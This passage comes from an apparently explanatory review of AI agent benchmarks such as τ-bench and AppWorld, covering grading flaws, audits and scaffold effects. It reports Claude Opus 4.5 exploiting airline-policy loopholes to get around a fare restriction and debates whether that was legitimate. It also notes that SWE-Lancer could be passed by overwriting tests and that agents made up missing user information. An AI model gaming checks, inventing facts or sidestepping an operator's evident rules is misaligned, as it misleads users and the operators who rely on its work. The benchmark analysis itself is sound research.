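| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 went from last place to first in the airline domain. The original differences between models were small enough to be chance, but GPT-5's 33.6-point rise was too large for that. Part of the rise may come from the clearer instructions, which make tasks easier as well as fairer.

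Princeton University's agent leaderboard, HAL, treats 24 of the 50 airline tasks as defective, which matches the number of airline corrections in a paper it cites by Cuadron and colleagues. On the full set, listed as *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the best success rate is 58.8%. An agent that solved only the 26 sound tasks would score 52%, so the top agent must have passed some of the defective ones too. On the 26 sound tasks alone, listed as *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the best success rate is 83.1%.

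The figure of 24 probably overstates the number of wrong grades. One correction allows the same changes in a different order, and another removes some needless searches from the answer key. Neither should affect grades based only on the final database.

At least one correction is also debatable. In that task, a customer claims that someone approved their cancellation over the phone, and under the new answer key, the agent should look up the reservation and then cancel it. None of the 13 airline tools looks up phone calls, so an agent passes by trusting a claim it can't verify.

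The corrections probably do little to lower the score of an agent that does nothing. According to the published list, four airline tasks that used to require no change to the database now require one, but four others that used to require a change no longer do.

HAL found a different problem in one of its own scaffolds, which showed the agent a few worked examples before each task. The file of examples included tasks from the test itself. The *TAU-bench Airline* page reports that HAL removed all results from this scaffold in December 2025. Checking a model's training data would not have revealed this contamination, because it came from the scaffold.

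### Mistakes that change the database

Cuadron and colleagues also examined which mistakes cause agents to fail by comparing the number of tool calls in each attempt with the number in a successful one. Each extra or missing call that changes the database reduced the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain. Each extra or missing call that only looks something up reduced the odds by 1% to 19%.

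This result is partly due to how τ-bench grades. A look-up doesn't change the database, so an unnecessary one cannot directly cause a failure. In a real company, it could still waste a customer's time or expose private data.

The finding led to a safeguard, also called SABER. Before the agent changes the database, a second model describes the change in plain words and asks the customer to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes parts of the conversation that no longer matter. On the corrected airline tasks, SABER raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. But on the corrected retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

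### Mistakes by the simulated customer

A simulated customer who doesn't follow her instructions can make an agent fail. In Yao and colleagues' example conversation for Mia's task, she responds to the offer of cancelling and rebooking with "Oh… In that case just cancel it", although her instructions say she wants a new flight. If she ended the conversation there, an agent that had done exactly as she asked would fail.

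Yao and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a less bright lamp and accepted the agent's suggestion without checking its features. They argue that real customers also make mistakes and that a good agent should cope with them. This argument is reasonable when the agent can notice the mistake, as it can with the lamp, but less convincing in Mia's case, because the agent can't know what her instructions say.

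Mistakes by the simulated customer can greatly lower an agent's pass^k. Suppose a perfect agent fails only because the customer makes a mistake in one of every 20 conversations. Its success rate is 95%, but its pass^8 is only 66%. *τ-Voice*, a later version for spoken conversations, attributes 79% to 90% of failures to the agent, leaving 10% to 21% with other causes.

Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4, while Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4. Comparing two agents is fair only if the same model played the customer for both.

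### A permitted route that failed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed some airline tasks by finding a solution that the answer key did not include. The customers wanted to change basic economy flights, and the expected outcome was a refusal. But the policy let passengers upgrade to a higher cabin and change their flights once there, so Claude upgraded the reservation first and then changed the flights. In some cases, it could then move the customer back to the cheaper cabin.

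Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement, which dave-engineer (2025) quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*. In the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic discusses the same behaviour as a policy loophole.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes further details from the system card. Claude also used a second loophole, treating cancellation and rebooking as different from changing a reservation. The behaviour appeared without any instruction to look for loopholes, and it seemed to come from empathy with customers in difficult situations. It disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that agents must not use any indirect route to a change.

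There is a good case that Claude was right about the upgrade, because it followed the rules as written and the customer paid for the higher cabin. Cuadron and colleagues read the policy the same way, and two of their corrected tasks accept an upgrade from basic economy followed by a change of flights. Cancelling and rebooking is also the right answer in Mia's task, where the reservation is less than 24 hours old.

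The case against Claude is that the airline evidently did not want basic economy passengers to change their flights. A human employee who suspected this might have asked a manager before helping the customer get around the rule. Moving the passenger back to basic economy afterwards is especially hard to defend, because the passenger ends up with both the cheap ticket and the changed flight.

The grader fails an agent if the database differs from the expected one, whether the agent broke a rule or found a permitted solution that the benchmark's builders had missed. The second kind of failure should become more common as models improve, so the best agents' failures will be harder to interpret without reading their conversations.

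Accepting several outcomes as correct helps when the benchmark's builders know what those outcomes are. τ-bench Verified does this in an airline task where the passenger may end up with either no checked bags or three free ones. When an agent finds a solution the builders didn't expect, rewriting the policy is a better remedy, and Anthropic's test suggests that it works. But real companies also have ambiguous rules, so a separate test of what agents do when a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose would be useful.

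### τ²-bench: customers with tools of their own

In the original benchmark, the customer can only talk. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 with a new telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the work.

Suppose a customer's phone has no mobile data. The agent can check whether the account is active, but only the customer can look at the phone's settings and switch off airplane mode. Only whoever makes a tool call can see its result, so the agent has to ask what the customer sees. An agent that identifies the problem correctly can still fail if it gives the customer unclear instructions.

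Giving the simulated customer tools makes the tasks closer to real technical support than the original ones. It also makes the model playing the customer more important, because that model must now use the tools correctly as well as follow its instructions. τ²-bench has 114 telecom tasks, 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to Cuadron and colleagues, the benchmark kept the errors in the original airline and retail tasks.

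### τ³-bench: corrections, bank documents and phone calls

In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which corrected many of these errors. The corrections came from Amazon's audit and from other users of the benchmark, including Anthropic. The new version fixes wrong answers and ambiguous instructions and has stricter grading, so older scores are not directly comparable with new ones.

τ³-bench also has a banking domain. In the other domains, the agent gets the whole policy in its prompt, but here it must search 698 documents with a total of about 195,000 tokens. Some tools appear only in these documents, and the agent can't use them until it finds them. If a customer disputes a payment, for example, the agent may have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit.

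The best model at release, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra supplied exactly the documents needed for each task, the best result rose only to about 40%. Finding information was therefore a smaller problem than understanding and acting on it. Agents that could search the documents freely with terminal commands did better than those limited to semantic search, but they took longer to respond.

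Another addition, τ-Voice, replaces text with live phone calls. The simulated caller may have an accent, a bad connection or a noisy background, and may interrupt the agent. Many calls go wrong at the start, when the agent mishears a name or email address and can't confirm the caller's identity.

Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks in four domains. Retail, airline and telecom account for 278, which leaves 97 for banking. The voice version uses the same 278 tasks. The table gives the most recent success rates for each part. The banking figure comes from Barres, in *news*.

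| Part of the benchmark | Tasks | Success rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, airline and telecom, by text with reasoning | 278 | about 85% | March 2026 |
| The same domains by voice, clear audio | 278 | 31–51% | March 2026 |
| The same domains by voice, realistic audio | 278 | 26–38% | March 2026 |
| Banking, by text | 97 | 37.4% | May 2026 |

Voice agents score lower than text agents even with clear audio, and much of that gap is probably because voice agents have little time to reason before they reply. Text agents without reasoning scored about 54%, only slightly more than the best voice agent with clear audio. The best banking score rose by 12 percentage points in the two months after release, and newer models have probably raised it further.

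### Building tasks from sequences of tools

As agents approached the maximum score on the older domains, researchers looked for ways to write harder tasks automatically. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (May 2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, argue that the old tasks were also too similar. Task writers usually think of a situation first and then work out which tools it requires, so they tend to use the same few combinations. TASTE instead generates a varied set of tool sequences first and then writes a task for each one.

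To generate a sequence, TASTE picks one tool at a time based on the tools just before it. A language model judges whether each finished sequence could plausibly solve a real customer's problem, and TASTE keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences. The probability of choosing tool *t* after the recent tools *c* is

P(*t* | *c*) ∝ [S⁺(*t* | *c*) / S⁻(*t* | *c*)^λ]^T

S⁺ and S⁻ estimate how often *t* follows *c* in plausible and implausible sequences. The constant λ sets the weight given to the implausible ones, and T controls how strongly TASTE favours the tools with the highest ratios.

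Suppose λ and T are both 1, and the agent has just cancelled a reservation. If booking a new one comes next in 30% of plausible cases and 10% of implausible ones, its ratio is 3. If changing the cancelled reservation comes next in 1% of plausible cases and 20% of implausible ones, its ratio is 0.05. TASTE is then 60 times as likely to choose the booking as the change.

TASTE generates 2,000 sequences for a domain, groups similar ones and takes a typical sequence from each group. A language model then writes the customer's instructions and the database records. To check that the task is solvable, a second agent attempts it with hints, which are the correct tool calls in random order with some details missing. Finally, TASTE makes the task harder by making the customer vaguer and less cooperative and by adding misleading entries to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the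 customer wants.

The result is τᶜ-bench, a new set of tasks for the three domains of τ²-bench. Keren and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agent and simulated customer. Gemini 3 Flash solved 82% to 94% of the old tasks but only 28% to 61% of the new ones. The new tasks also required more than twice as many different combinations of tools.

Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on the old tasks often do not reflect a robust ability to solve such problems. The drop is large enough to show that Gemini 3 Flash had not mastered customer service. But TASTE changed the tool sequences and made the customers and databases harder to deal with, so the drop does not show how much of the model's success on the old tasks depended on familiar tool sequences.

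Some of the new tasks may also be unfair. The check with hints shows that an agent can reach the expected outcome, but not that this is the only acceptable one. The audit of the original tasks found that vaguer customers make that problem more likely.

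## AppWorld and code that operates everyday apps

*AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can do everyday digital chores, such as returning a shirt or collecting money for a shared dinner, by writing code that operates several apps. The agent works for one person and can choose from 457 functions, whereas a τ-bench agent serves a company's customers with a small set of tools. The grading is also designed to detect collateral damage, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not call for.

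### Nine apps and about 100 people

The apps are simplified copies of Amazon, Spotify, Gmail, the payment service Venmo, the bill-splitting service Splitwise, the to-do list Todoist and the note-taking app SimpleNote, plus a phone and a file system. The agent operates them through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are functions that let one program control another. One API might list a user's orders, and another might send a payment.

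*ProST* (2025) reports that the apps' data fill 370,000 rows in 101 database tables. According to *Position* (2026), the data describe the digital lives of about 100 invented people, some of whom are relatives or roommates. An instruction can therefore mention "my roommates", and the agent has to find out who they are before it sends them simulated money on Venmo.

There are also two helper apps. ApiDocs contains the documentation for the APIs, and Supervisor represents the person who gave the agent its task.

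### Why the agent writes code in rounds

Suppose a user wants to request money from every coworker who has not yet paid for a dinner. An agent limited to single tool calls would need one call for each page of payments and another for each request, and every result would take up space in its context. An agent that writes code can use a single loop to read all the payments, compare them with the guest list and send a request to anyone who still owes money. Trivedi and colleagues built AppWorld because existing tests of tool use covered only tasks that needed a simple sequence of API calls.

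The agent writes a few lines of Python, runs them, and reads the output or error message before writing more. It can't write the whole program in advance because it doesn't yet know where the guest list is or what inputs the payment API requires. Values computed in one round stay available in the next. A task involves 1.8 apps and 9.5 APIs on average, and a solution takes about 50 lines of code.

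*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares writing code with making single tool calls on an extended version of AppWorld in which the agent must also consult its user. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of the tasks with code and 27.3% with single calls, and GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% and 24.2%. But on tasks that combined several difficulties, DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse with code (17.6%) than with single calls (18.6%).

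### 250 scenarios and two scores

AppWorld has 750 tasks, three from each of 250 scenarios. A scenario is a template such as "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon". A program for each scenario picks the user, fills in the blanks and adds the records the task needs to a copy of the database. The program also contains the grading tests and a sample solution, which shows that an agent can solve the task.

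*HyperAgent* (2026) lists AppWorld's scenarios as 35 for training, 20 for development, 56 in the normal test set (168 tasks) and 139 in the challenge test set (417 tasks). *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) found 90 training tasks in the released version instead of the published 105.

Challenge tasks need longer and more complicated interactions, and they may involve apps that do not appear in the training tasks. An agent trained in AppWorld must learn those apps from their documentation. For an agent that has never trained there, every simulated app is new, so challenge tasks differ from the others mainly in difficulty.

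Task goal completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every test. Scenario goal completion is the share of scenarios in which it completes all three tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt ten scenarios, or 30 tasks. The first completes six scenarios and two other tasks, while the second completes two tasks in every scenario. Both complete 20 tasks, or 67%, but the first scores 60% on scenarios and the second scores 0%.

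Task and scenario scores can rank agents differently. *AppWorld Normal*, a page on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, includes two GPT-4o entries. One completed 75 tasks (44.6%) but only 13 of the 56 scenarios, while the other completed 57 tasks (33.9%) and 15 scenarios.

Scenario completion, like τ-bench's pass^k, requires every attempt in a set to succeed. Pass^k repeats the same task, whereas a scenario varies the task's details. A low scenario score can mean that an agent handles only some variants or that it fails at random. An agent with an independent 90% chance of completing each of a scenario's three tasks would complete about 73% of scenarios, even if no variant was harder for it than another.

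### Returning a shirt and buying a larger one

In an invented example, a user named Dana asks the agent to return the last shirt she ordered on Amazon and buy the same one a size larger. She has ordered three shirts, most recently a blue one in medium. She has since ordered a kettle, and she has a toaster in her cart.

The agent begins with a plan: find the latest shirt, request a return, find the same shirt in large and order it. It then asks ApiDocs for a list of Amazon's APIs and opens the entries it expects to need. One of them explains that orders arrive in pages, so the agent can't assume that the first reply contains them all. It writes a loop, shown here in simplified form with invented names:

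```
shirts = []
page = 0
while True:
    orders = amazon.show_orders(page=page)
    if not orders:
        break
    for order in orders:
        for item in order["items"]:
            if item["type"] == "shirt":
                shirts.append((order["date"], order["id"], item))
    page += 1
latest = max(shirts, key=lambda s: s[0])
print(latest)
```

The output shows the blue shirt in medium. An agent that had picked Dana's latest order would have returned the kettle. In the next round, the agent requests the return and checks the reply, then searches for the shirt in large and adds it to the cart.

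If the agent checks out the whole cart, Dana will also get the toaster she had saved there, but if it empties the cart first, she will lose her saved item. It could take the toaster out, order the shirt and put the toaster back, or use an API that orders a single product, if there is one. Once the order has gone through, the agent reports that it has finished.

### How the grader detects collateral damage

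AppWorld's grader compares the databases before and after the attempt. Its tests check that the agent made all the expected changes and no unexpected ones. For Dana's request, they could treat the possible differences like this:

| Difference between the two databases | Result |
|---|---|
| A return for the blue shirt in medium | Required |
| An order for one blue shirt in large | Required |
| A record of the payment | Allowed |
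| An order for the toaster | Fails the task |
| The toaster missing from the cart | Fails the task |
| A return for one of the older shirts | Fails the task |

If Δ is the set of all changes, *R* the required ones and *A* all the permitted ones, including those in *R*, the agent passes when

*R* ⊆ Δ ⊆ *A*

A grader that checked only whether the goal was met would test *R* ⊆ Δ, so it would pass the agent that also bought a toaster. τ-bench's comparison with one correct database would catch the extra purchase, but it would also reject harmless differences. AppWorld's task writers can allow some of these differences, such as paying with either of two cards, so agents can solve a task in different ways.

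The comparison can't detect an agent that reads private data without changing anything. Suppose the agent searches all of Dana's email for the order confirmation and opens messages from her doctor. Reading them doesn't change the databases, so the agent gets the same grade as one that looked only at her orders. If it forwarded one of those messages, the sent email would show up as a change. To catch unnecessary reading, a grader would have to examine the API calls in the trajectory and decide which ones the task justified.

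### An audit that sent the same request twice

The tests can also miss a change that the test writers didn't anticipate. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for such gaps by altering correct solutions and grading them again. He used 48 tasks from 16 scenarios in the training and development sets. Before each grading, a separate program counted the changes in the database.

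One task is to request money from coworkers after a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. When Abrich repeated the last one, a coworker received two identical requests, yet every test passed. The tests matched new requests to the expected amounts by recipient, which merged the duplicate with the original, and no test counted the requests. The same gap let an agent add a song to a queue twice without failing.

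In 11 of the 16 scenarios, the repeated call added nothing to the database, so this edit was a limited test. Among the other five, the tests caught the duplicate in three and missed it in the dinner and song scenarios, which account for six tasks. But they rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left something out or changed a value.

He repaired the two faulty scenarios by adding a test that counts the new records. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct solutions. They also accepted 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of these runs, the agent started playing music although the user had only asked it to add songs to the queue. Both versions of the tests passed this run, so counting records does not catch every kind of collateral damage.

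Real agents sometimes send duplicate payment requests. Among 249 runs from 2024 in which an agent requested a payment, 29 repeated the same call, and six of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed for various reasons, so none of the duplicates led to an undeserved pass. However, these runs came from the test sets, which Abrich's altered solutions did not cover.

His results show that AppWorld's grader has gaps, but they don't show how many of its passes are wrong. He wrote the alterations after reading the tests, and the only extra change he tried in AppWorld was to repeat the last call. He also runs a company that makes tools for checking the effects of automated actions. According to his review of other audits, Gao and Zhou examined 300 AppWorld runs and found the evidence consistent with all 220 recorded successes, but they didn't check for changes outside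 the task.

The gap in the dinner scenario could also affect training, because all three of its tasks are in the released training set. Abrich points out that three published training methods would give full reward to an agent that makes a duplicate request, just as they would to one that doesn't. Such training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates.

### From GPT-4o to trained agents

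GPT-4o was the best model in 2024, completing 48.8% of tasks and 32.1% of scenarios in the normal set. Every other model scored at least 16 percentage points lower on the normal tasks. *AppWorld Challenge*, also on the HAL site, lists GPT-4o at 30.2% of tasks and 13.0% of scenarios in the challenge set.

Since then, some teams have built better scaffolds around existing models, and others have trained small models in AppWorld. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects results of both kinds. The table shows some of the best results, in percent, with GPT-4o's for comparison.

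| Agent | Model | Normal tasks | Normal scenarios | Challenge tasks | Challenge scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted** | | | | | |
| Best entry of 2024 | GPT-4o | 48.8 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 13.0 |
| CUGA (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 48.2 |
| ReAct, a simple loop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9 | 70.3 | – | – |
| ASSAY (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.3 | 75.3 | – | – |
| **Trained in AppWorld** | | | | | |
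| LOOP (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 53.6 | 47.2 | 28.8 |
| CANOPY (2026) | Qwen3-14B | 86.9 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 50.4 |

ASSAY gives the model written advice on how to do tasks and leaves out advice that does not help. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 5.4 points higher than the simple loop, so the model could already do most of the tasks without it.

The HCL-GP system scored about 98% on both test sets with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pu and colleagues do not consider this score comparable to those of the other agents in the table, because HCL-GP works on a scenario's tasks together and can debug its solutions during the test. The other agents work on each task separately.

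CANOPY is Pu and colleagues' own agent. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the 90 released training tasks, with a reward of 1 if an attempt passed every test and 0 otherwise. In each of 90 training steps, the model made 32 attempts at every task, or about 259,000 attempts in all. The training method compares attempts at the same task with each other, so it learns nothing from a task when all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include both a success and a failure is

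*P* = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a hard task with a success rate of 5%, this chance is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Earlier teams had used at most eight and sometimes dropped the hardest tasks because they considered them harmful to training. When Pu and colleagues used eight, the agent's score on normal tasks fell by 16.4 points. They trained each version only once, and the one with eight attempts also had less data overall, so the lower chance may not explain the whole drop.

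The 86.9% in the table comes from a single run submitted to the leaderboard. Over four runs with the same settings, CANOPY averaged 83.2% on normal tasks and 66.1% on challenge tasks, up from 32.4% and 19.7% before training. These averages put it level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simple loop.

Trained agents may succeed partly because they are familiar with the apps in the training set. LOOP and CUGA scored almost the same on normal tasks, but on the challenge set LOOP fell by 25.4 points and CUGA by 15.6. CANOPY fell by 19.3 points. The agents differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of familiarity, but the challenge score is the more relevant one for a developer who wants an agent for new apps.

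In the most recent result for a prompted agent on challenge tasks, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original tasks and 70.6% of the scenarios. These percentages match 87 of 102 tasks and 24 of 34 scenarios, so they apparently cover only the 34 challenge scenarios used to build AppWorld-UL. GPT-5.5's score on the full challenge set may differ.

Some published AppWorld scores include partial credit, so they are not comparable with these. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), for example, reports the average share of tests that an agent passes.

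### When the user has to be asked

AppWorld's instructions contain everything the agent needs, whereas real users forget details and ask for things that are unavailable. AppWorld-UL has 516 tasks in which the agent must ask or tell the user something before it can finish. In a version of Dana's task, the agent might find two recent shirts and have to ask which one to return. The larger size might be sold out, so Dana would have to choose something else. Or its price might have risen, so the agent would need her approval before buying it.

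As in τ-bench, a language model plays the user, but here it can reveal only the answers on a fixed list. If the agent asks about anything else, the user tells it to decide for itself. Chen and colleagues checked 312 replies and found four errors (1.3%). To pass, the agent must also ask every question the task requires.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the user's answers in advance, its success rate with code rose from 41.8% to 78.1%, so most of the difficulty came from the conversation with the user, not the apps. Agents often failed to notice that information was missing, or noticed and made it up. Some asked questions too vague to get useful help, and others forgot the original instructions after the user replied.

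### What the simulated world leaves out

AppWorld's APIs are documented and behave predictably, so a high score is weak evidence of how well an agent would operate the same services through a browser. The invented people are also easier to deal with than real ones, because in the original tasks nobody changes their mind halfway through and no attacker plants instructions for the agent in an email.

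The task design is public too. StonyBrookNLP, the research group that maintains the benchmark, encrypts the agents' outputs on its leaderboard, which should help prevent them from accidentally ending up in training data. But anyone can install the software that decrypts them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page already shows decrypted results for eight models on 521 tasks, along with the tasks' instructions. A developer could train on the test tasks, and no one could tell from the scores alone.

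## What the five benchmarks measure and what they leave out

The same percentage means something different on each of the five benchmarks, because they differ in where the tasks come from, what the agent can do and what counts as success. The table describes the original version of each benchmark.

| | AgentBench | WebArena | SWE-bench | τ-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Annotators, language models and older tests | 241 templates by its builders | Issues that developers resolved on GitHub | Customer requests by its builders | 250 scenario programs by its builders |
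| Environment | Eight, from a Linux terminal to a card game | Working copies of websites | Code repositories | A company database and a simulated customer | Nine simulated apps |
| Actions | Commands, queries or choices from a list | Clicks, typing, navigation | Changes to code | Tool calls and messages | Python code that calls the apps |
| Success | Depends on the environment, sometimes with partial credit | The right answer, page or change to a site | The developers' tests pass | The right database, and the right facts in the messages | All tests on the database changes pass |
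| Do side effects count? | In some environments | Rarely | If an existing test catches them | If they change the database | If they change the database and a test catches them |
| Do repeated trials count? | No | No | No | Yes, through pass^k | Partly, through three variants of each scenario |
| Main known flaw | Weights fixed by the models of 2023 | Graders reject correct answers | Unfair tests and contamination | Wrong answer keys, and credit for doing nothing | Some unwanted actions pass |

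### One score for several skills

Planning means working out which steps a task needs and in what order. Tool use means choosing the right tool and giving it the right inputs. Web skill means finding and using elements on a web page. None of the five benchmarks scores these skills separately, although each tests some of them more than others.

WebArena is the main test of web skill. Its tasks that span several sites also need planning, but an agent that plans a perfect route between Pittsburgh's museums and then can't save the file gets no credit. AgentBench has two web environments, and its separate scores at least show where a model is weak. SWE-bench, τ-bench and AppWorld don't need a browser. SWE-bench depends so heavily on programming knowledge that its score is poor evidence about planning in other fields. τ-bench mostly tests whether the agent gives its tools the right details and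 follows the rules. AppWorld probably requires the most planning of tool calls, since a typical task needs nine or ten different functions.

Two agents can get the same score but fail for different reasons. Suppose a task needs a sound plan, ten correct tool calls and a correct reading of a web page, and any mistake fails the task. One agent plans correctly 90% of the time, makes each call correctly 97% of the time and reads the page correctly 85% of the time. Its success rate is 0.90 × 0.97¹⁰ × 0.85, or about 56%. A second agent plans correctly 60% of the time but gets 99.5% of its calls and 99% of its pages right, which also gives about 56%. The first agent needs better tools or more careful checking, and the second needs better planning.

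Real agents can often recover from mistakes, which makes the score even harder to interpret. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search agents' trajectories for behaviours such as failed tool calls. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, the model found a failed tool call in 90% of unsuccessful runs and 84% of successful ones, so an agent's success rate there doesn't measure how accurately it calls tools.

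One remedy is to supply part of the solution and see how much the score rises, which shows how much that part of the task was limiting the agent. Several studies described earlier did this. Claude 2 solved more SWE-bench tasks when it received the right files, and GPT-5.5's success rate on AppWorld-UL almost doubled when it had the user's answers in advance.

### Tests of a single skill

PlanBench tests planning without an environment. The model reads a description of some blocks, the moves it can make and the stack it has to build, and then writes a complete plan. A program checks that every move is legal and that the plan reaches the goal. Some versions disguise the problem by replacing the names of objects and moves with unrelated or meaningless words, but keep the logic the same. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary block problems but only about half of the disguised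 ones. The disguised and longer problems are therefore better for comparing strong models than the ordinary ones, which are too easy.

TravelPlanner requires an agent to write a multi-day itinerary that fits a budget and the traveller's other conditions. In one setting, the agent has to look up flights, hotels and restaurants. In the other, it gets all this information at the start, so any remaining failures come from planning. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for only 0.6% of requests in early 2024, but that result is too old to support claims about the models of late 2026.

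The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard began as a test of tool calls alone. The model receives a request and descriptions of some functions, and the grader checks whether the model named the right function and filled in the right values. Later versions added conversations with several turns, and the 2025 version added web search and memory. The overall score now mixes skills much as the five benchmarks do, so the scores for single calls are a better measure of tool calling alone.

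A high score on a test of one isolated skill doesn't show that a model can combine that skill with others. A model may write correct plans when it is given all the facts, yet fail to change its plan when a tool returns something unexpected. End-to-end tests better predict whether an agent will finish a job, though isolated tests make it easier to find the cause of a failure.

### A checklist for benchmarks

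The flaws in the last row of the table are not unusual. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers had used or that had won academic awards, mostly between January 2024 and March 2025. They used the lessons to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, with parts on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies, such as keeping the answers out of the agent's reach or reporting how a trivial agent would score.

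They then scored ten of the 17. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Only Cybench, a test of hacking skills, satisfied every item on task and outcome validity. Eight of the ten were published without any mention of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

The survey did not include AgentBench or AppWorld. The other three benchmarks satisfied the following numbers of items, with SWE-bench Verified standing in for SWE-bench.

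| | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 13 |
| τ-bench | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 13 |
| WebArena | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 13 |

The checklist gives a full mark when a benchmark's builders took a reasonable precaution, and later audits found that some of these precautions had failed. τ-bench got a point for having correct answers, but HAL now treats 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks as defective. SWE-bench Verified got points for solvable tasks and for checked tests, but OpenAI later found 82 tasks with serious flaws. WebArena got points for accepting different wordings of an answer, but experts found that its graders failed at this.

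The number of points also doesn't measure how badly a flaw distorts the scores. SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, satisfied eight of the ten items on task validity, twice as many as WebArena. Yet an agent could score 100% on it by overwriting the tests, without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues estimated that WebArena's flaws inflated scores by at most 5.2%.

Scoring a benchmark also takes judgement. The study's main text criticizes WebArena for not validating its model judge, but the appendix gives WebArena a point for validating it.

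The checklist is much better at exposing particular flaws. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, they found that the grader accepted one type of attack whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. This flaw had inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The item on trivial agents is also useful. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page lists 26 results, 13 of them below the 38% that an agent would get by doing nothing.

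Even an accurate checklist score can go out of date. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software, and some of its browser tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. Some graders checked for page elements that no longer existed, so an agent could do what the task asked and still fail. They report that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the agent could have lost that much only if it had solved all 13, and the figure is best read as an upper limit.

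### How the scaffold changes the ranking

Even with a sound benchmark, a ranking depends on how the evaluators run the agents. Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton to compare agents under the same conditions. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including the airline part of τ-bench and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000.

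The researchers compared a specialized scaffold with their own general-purpose one on three benchmarks. The table shows some of the results on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard. "High" and "Medium" refer to how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Specialized scaffold | Cost | General scaffold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | $412 | 35.6% | $375 |
| o4-mini High | 26.7% | $61 | 35.6% | $45 |
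| GPT-5 Medium | 26.7% | $32 | 11.1% | $30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 24.4% | $72 | 37.8% | $66 |

Claude Opus 4.1 leads the other three models by more than 24 points with the specialized scaffold but ties with o4-mini with the general one. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from last place with the specialized scaffold to first with the general one. These models are now outdated, but any leaderboard that uses a single scaffold has the same problem, because its rankings can change with the scaffold.

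The specialized scaffold outperformed the general one for 9 of 12 models on CORE-Bench Hard and for 11 of 12 on the SWE-bench selection. But on GAIA, whose questions require web searches and work with files, Claude 3.7 Sonnet High scored 64.2% in the general scaffold and 35.8% in one designed for research. HAL left this comparison out of its main analysis because it hadn't run every model in both scaffolds.

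*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found an equally large effect in a controlled experiment. On questions of medium difficulty, Claude Opus scored 84% with its best scaffold and 56% with its worst. The best scaffold sometimes changed with the model or the level of difficulty, so a developer can't assume that a finding about one model will hold for another.

Evidence from programming suggests the opposite. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold altered a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Changing the model can have a much larger effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that the same programming scaffold scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

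These results could all be right. Good programming scaffolds offer similar abilities, since each lets the agent read and edit files and run tests. Scaffolds for web research may differ more in what they let the agent search for and open. Even in programming, though, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites gaps of nearly 48 points between scaffolds for a single model on HAL's SWE-bench selection. A gap that large may mean that the model barely worked with one of the scaffolds.

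### Cost, reasoning and step limits

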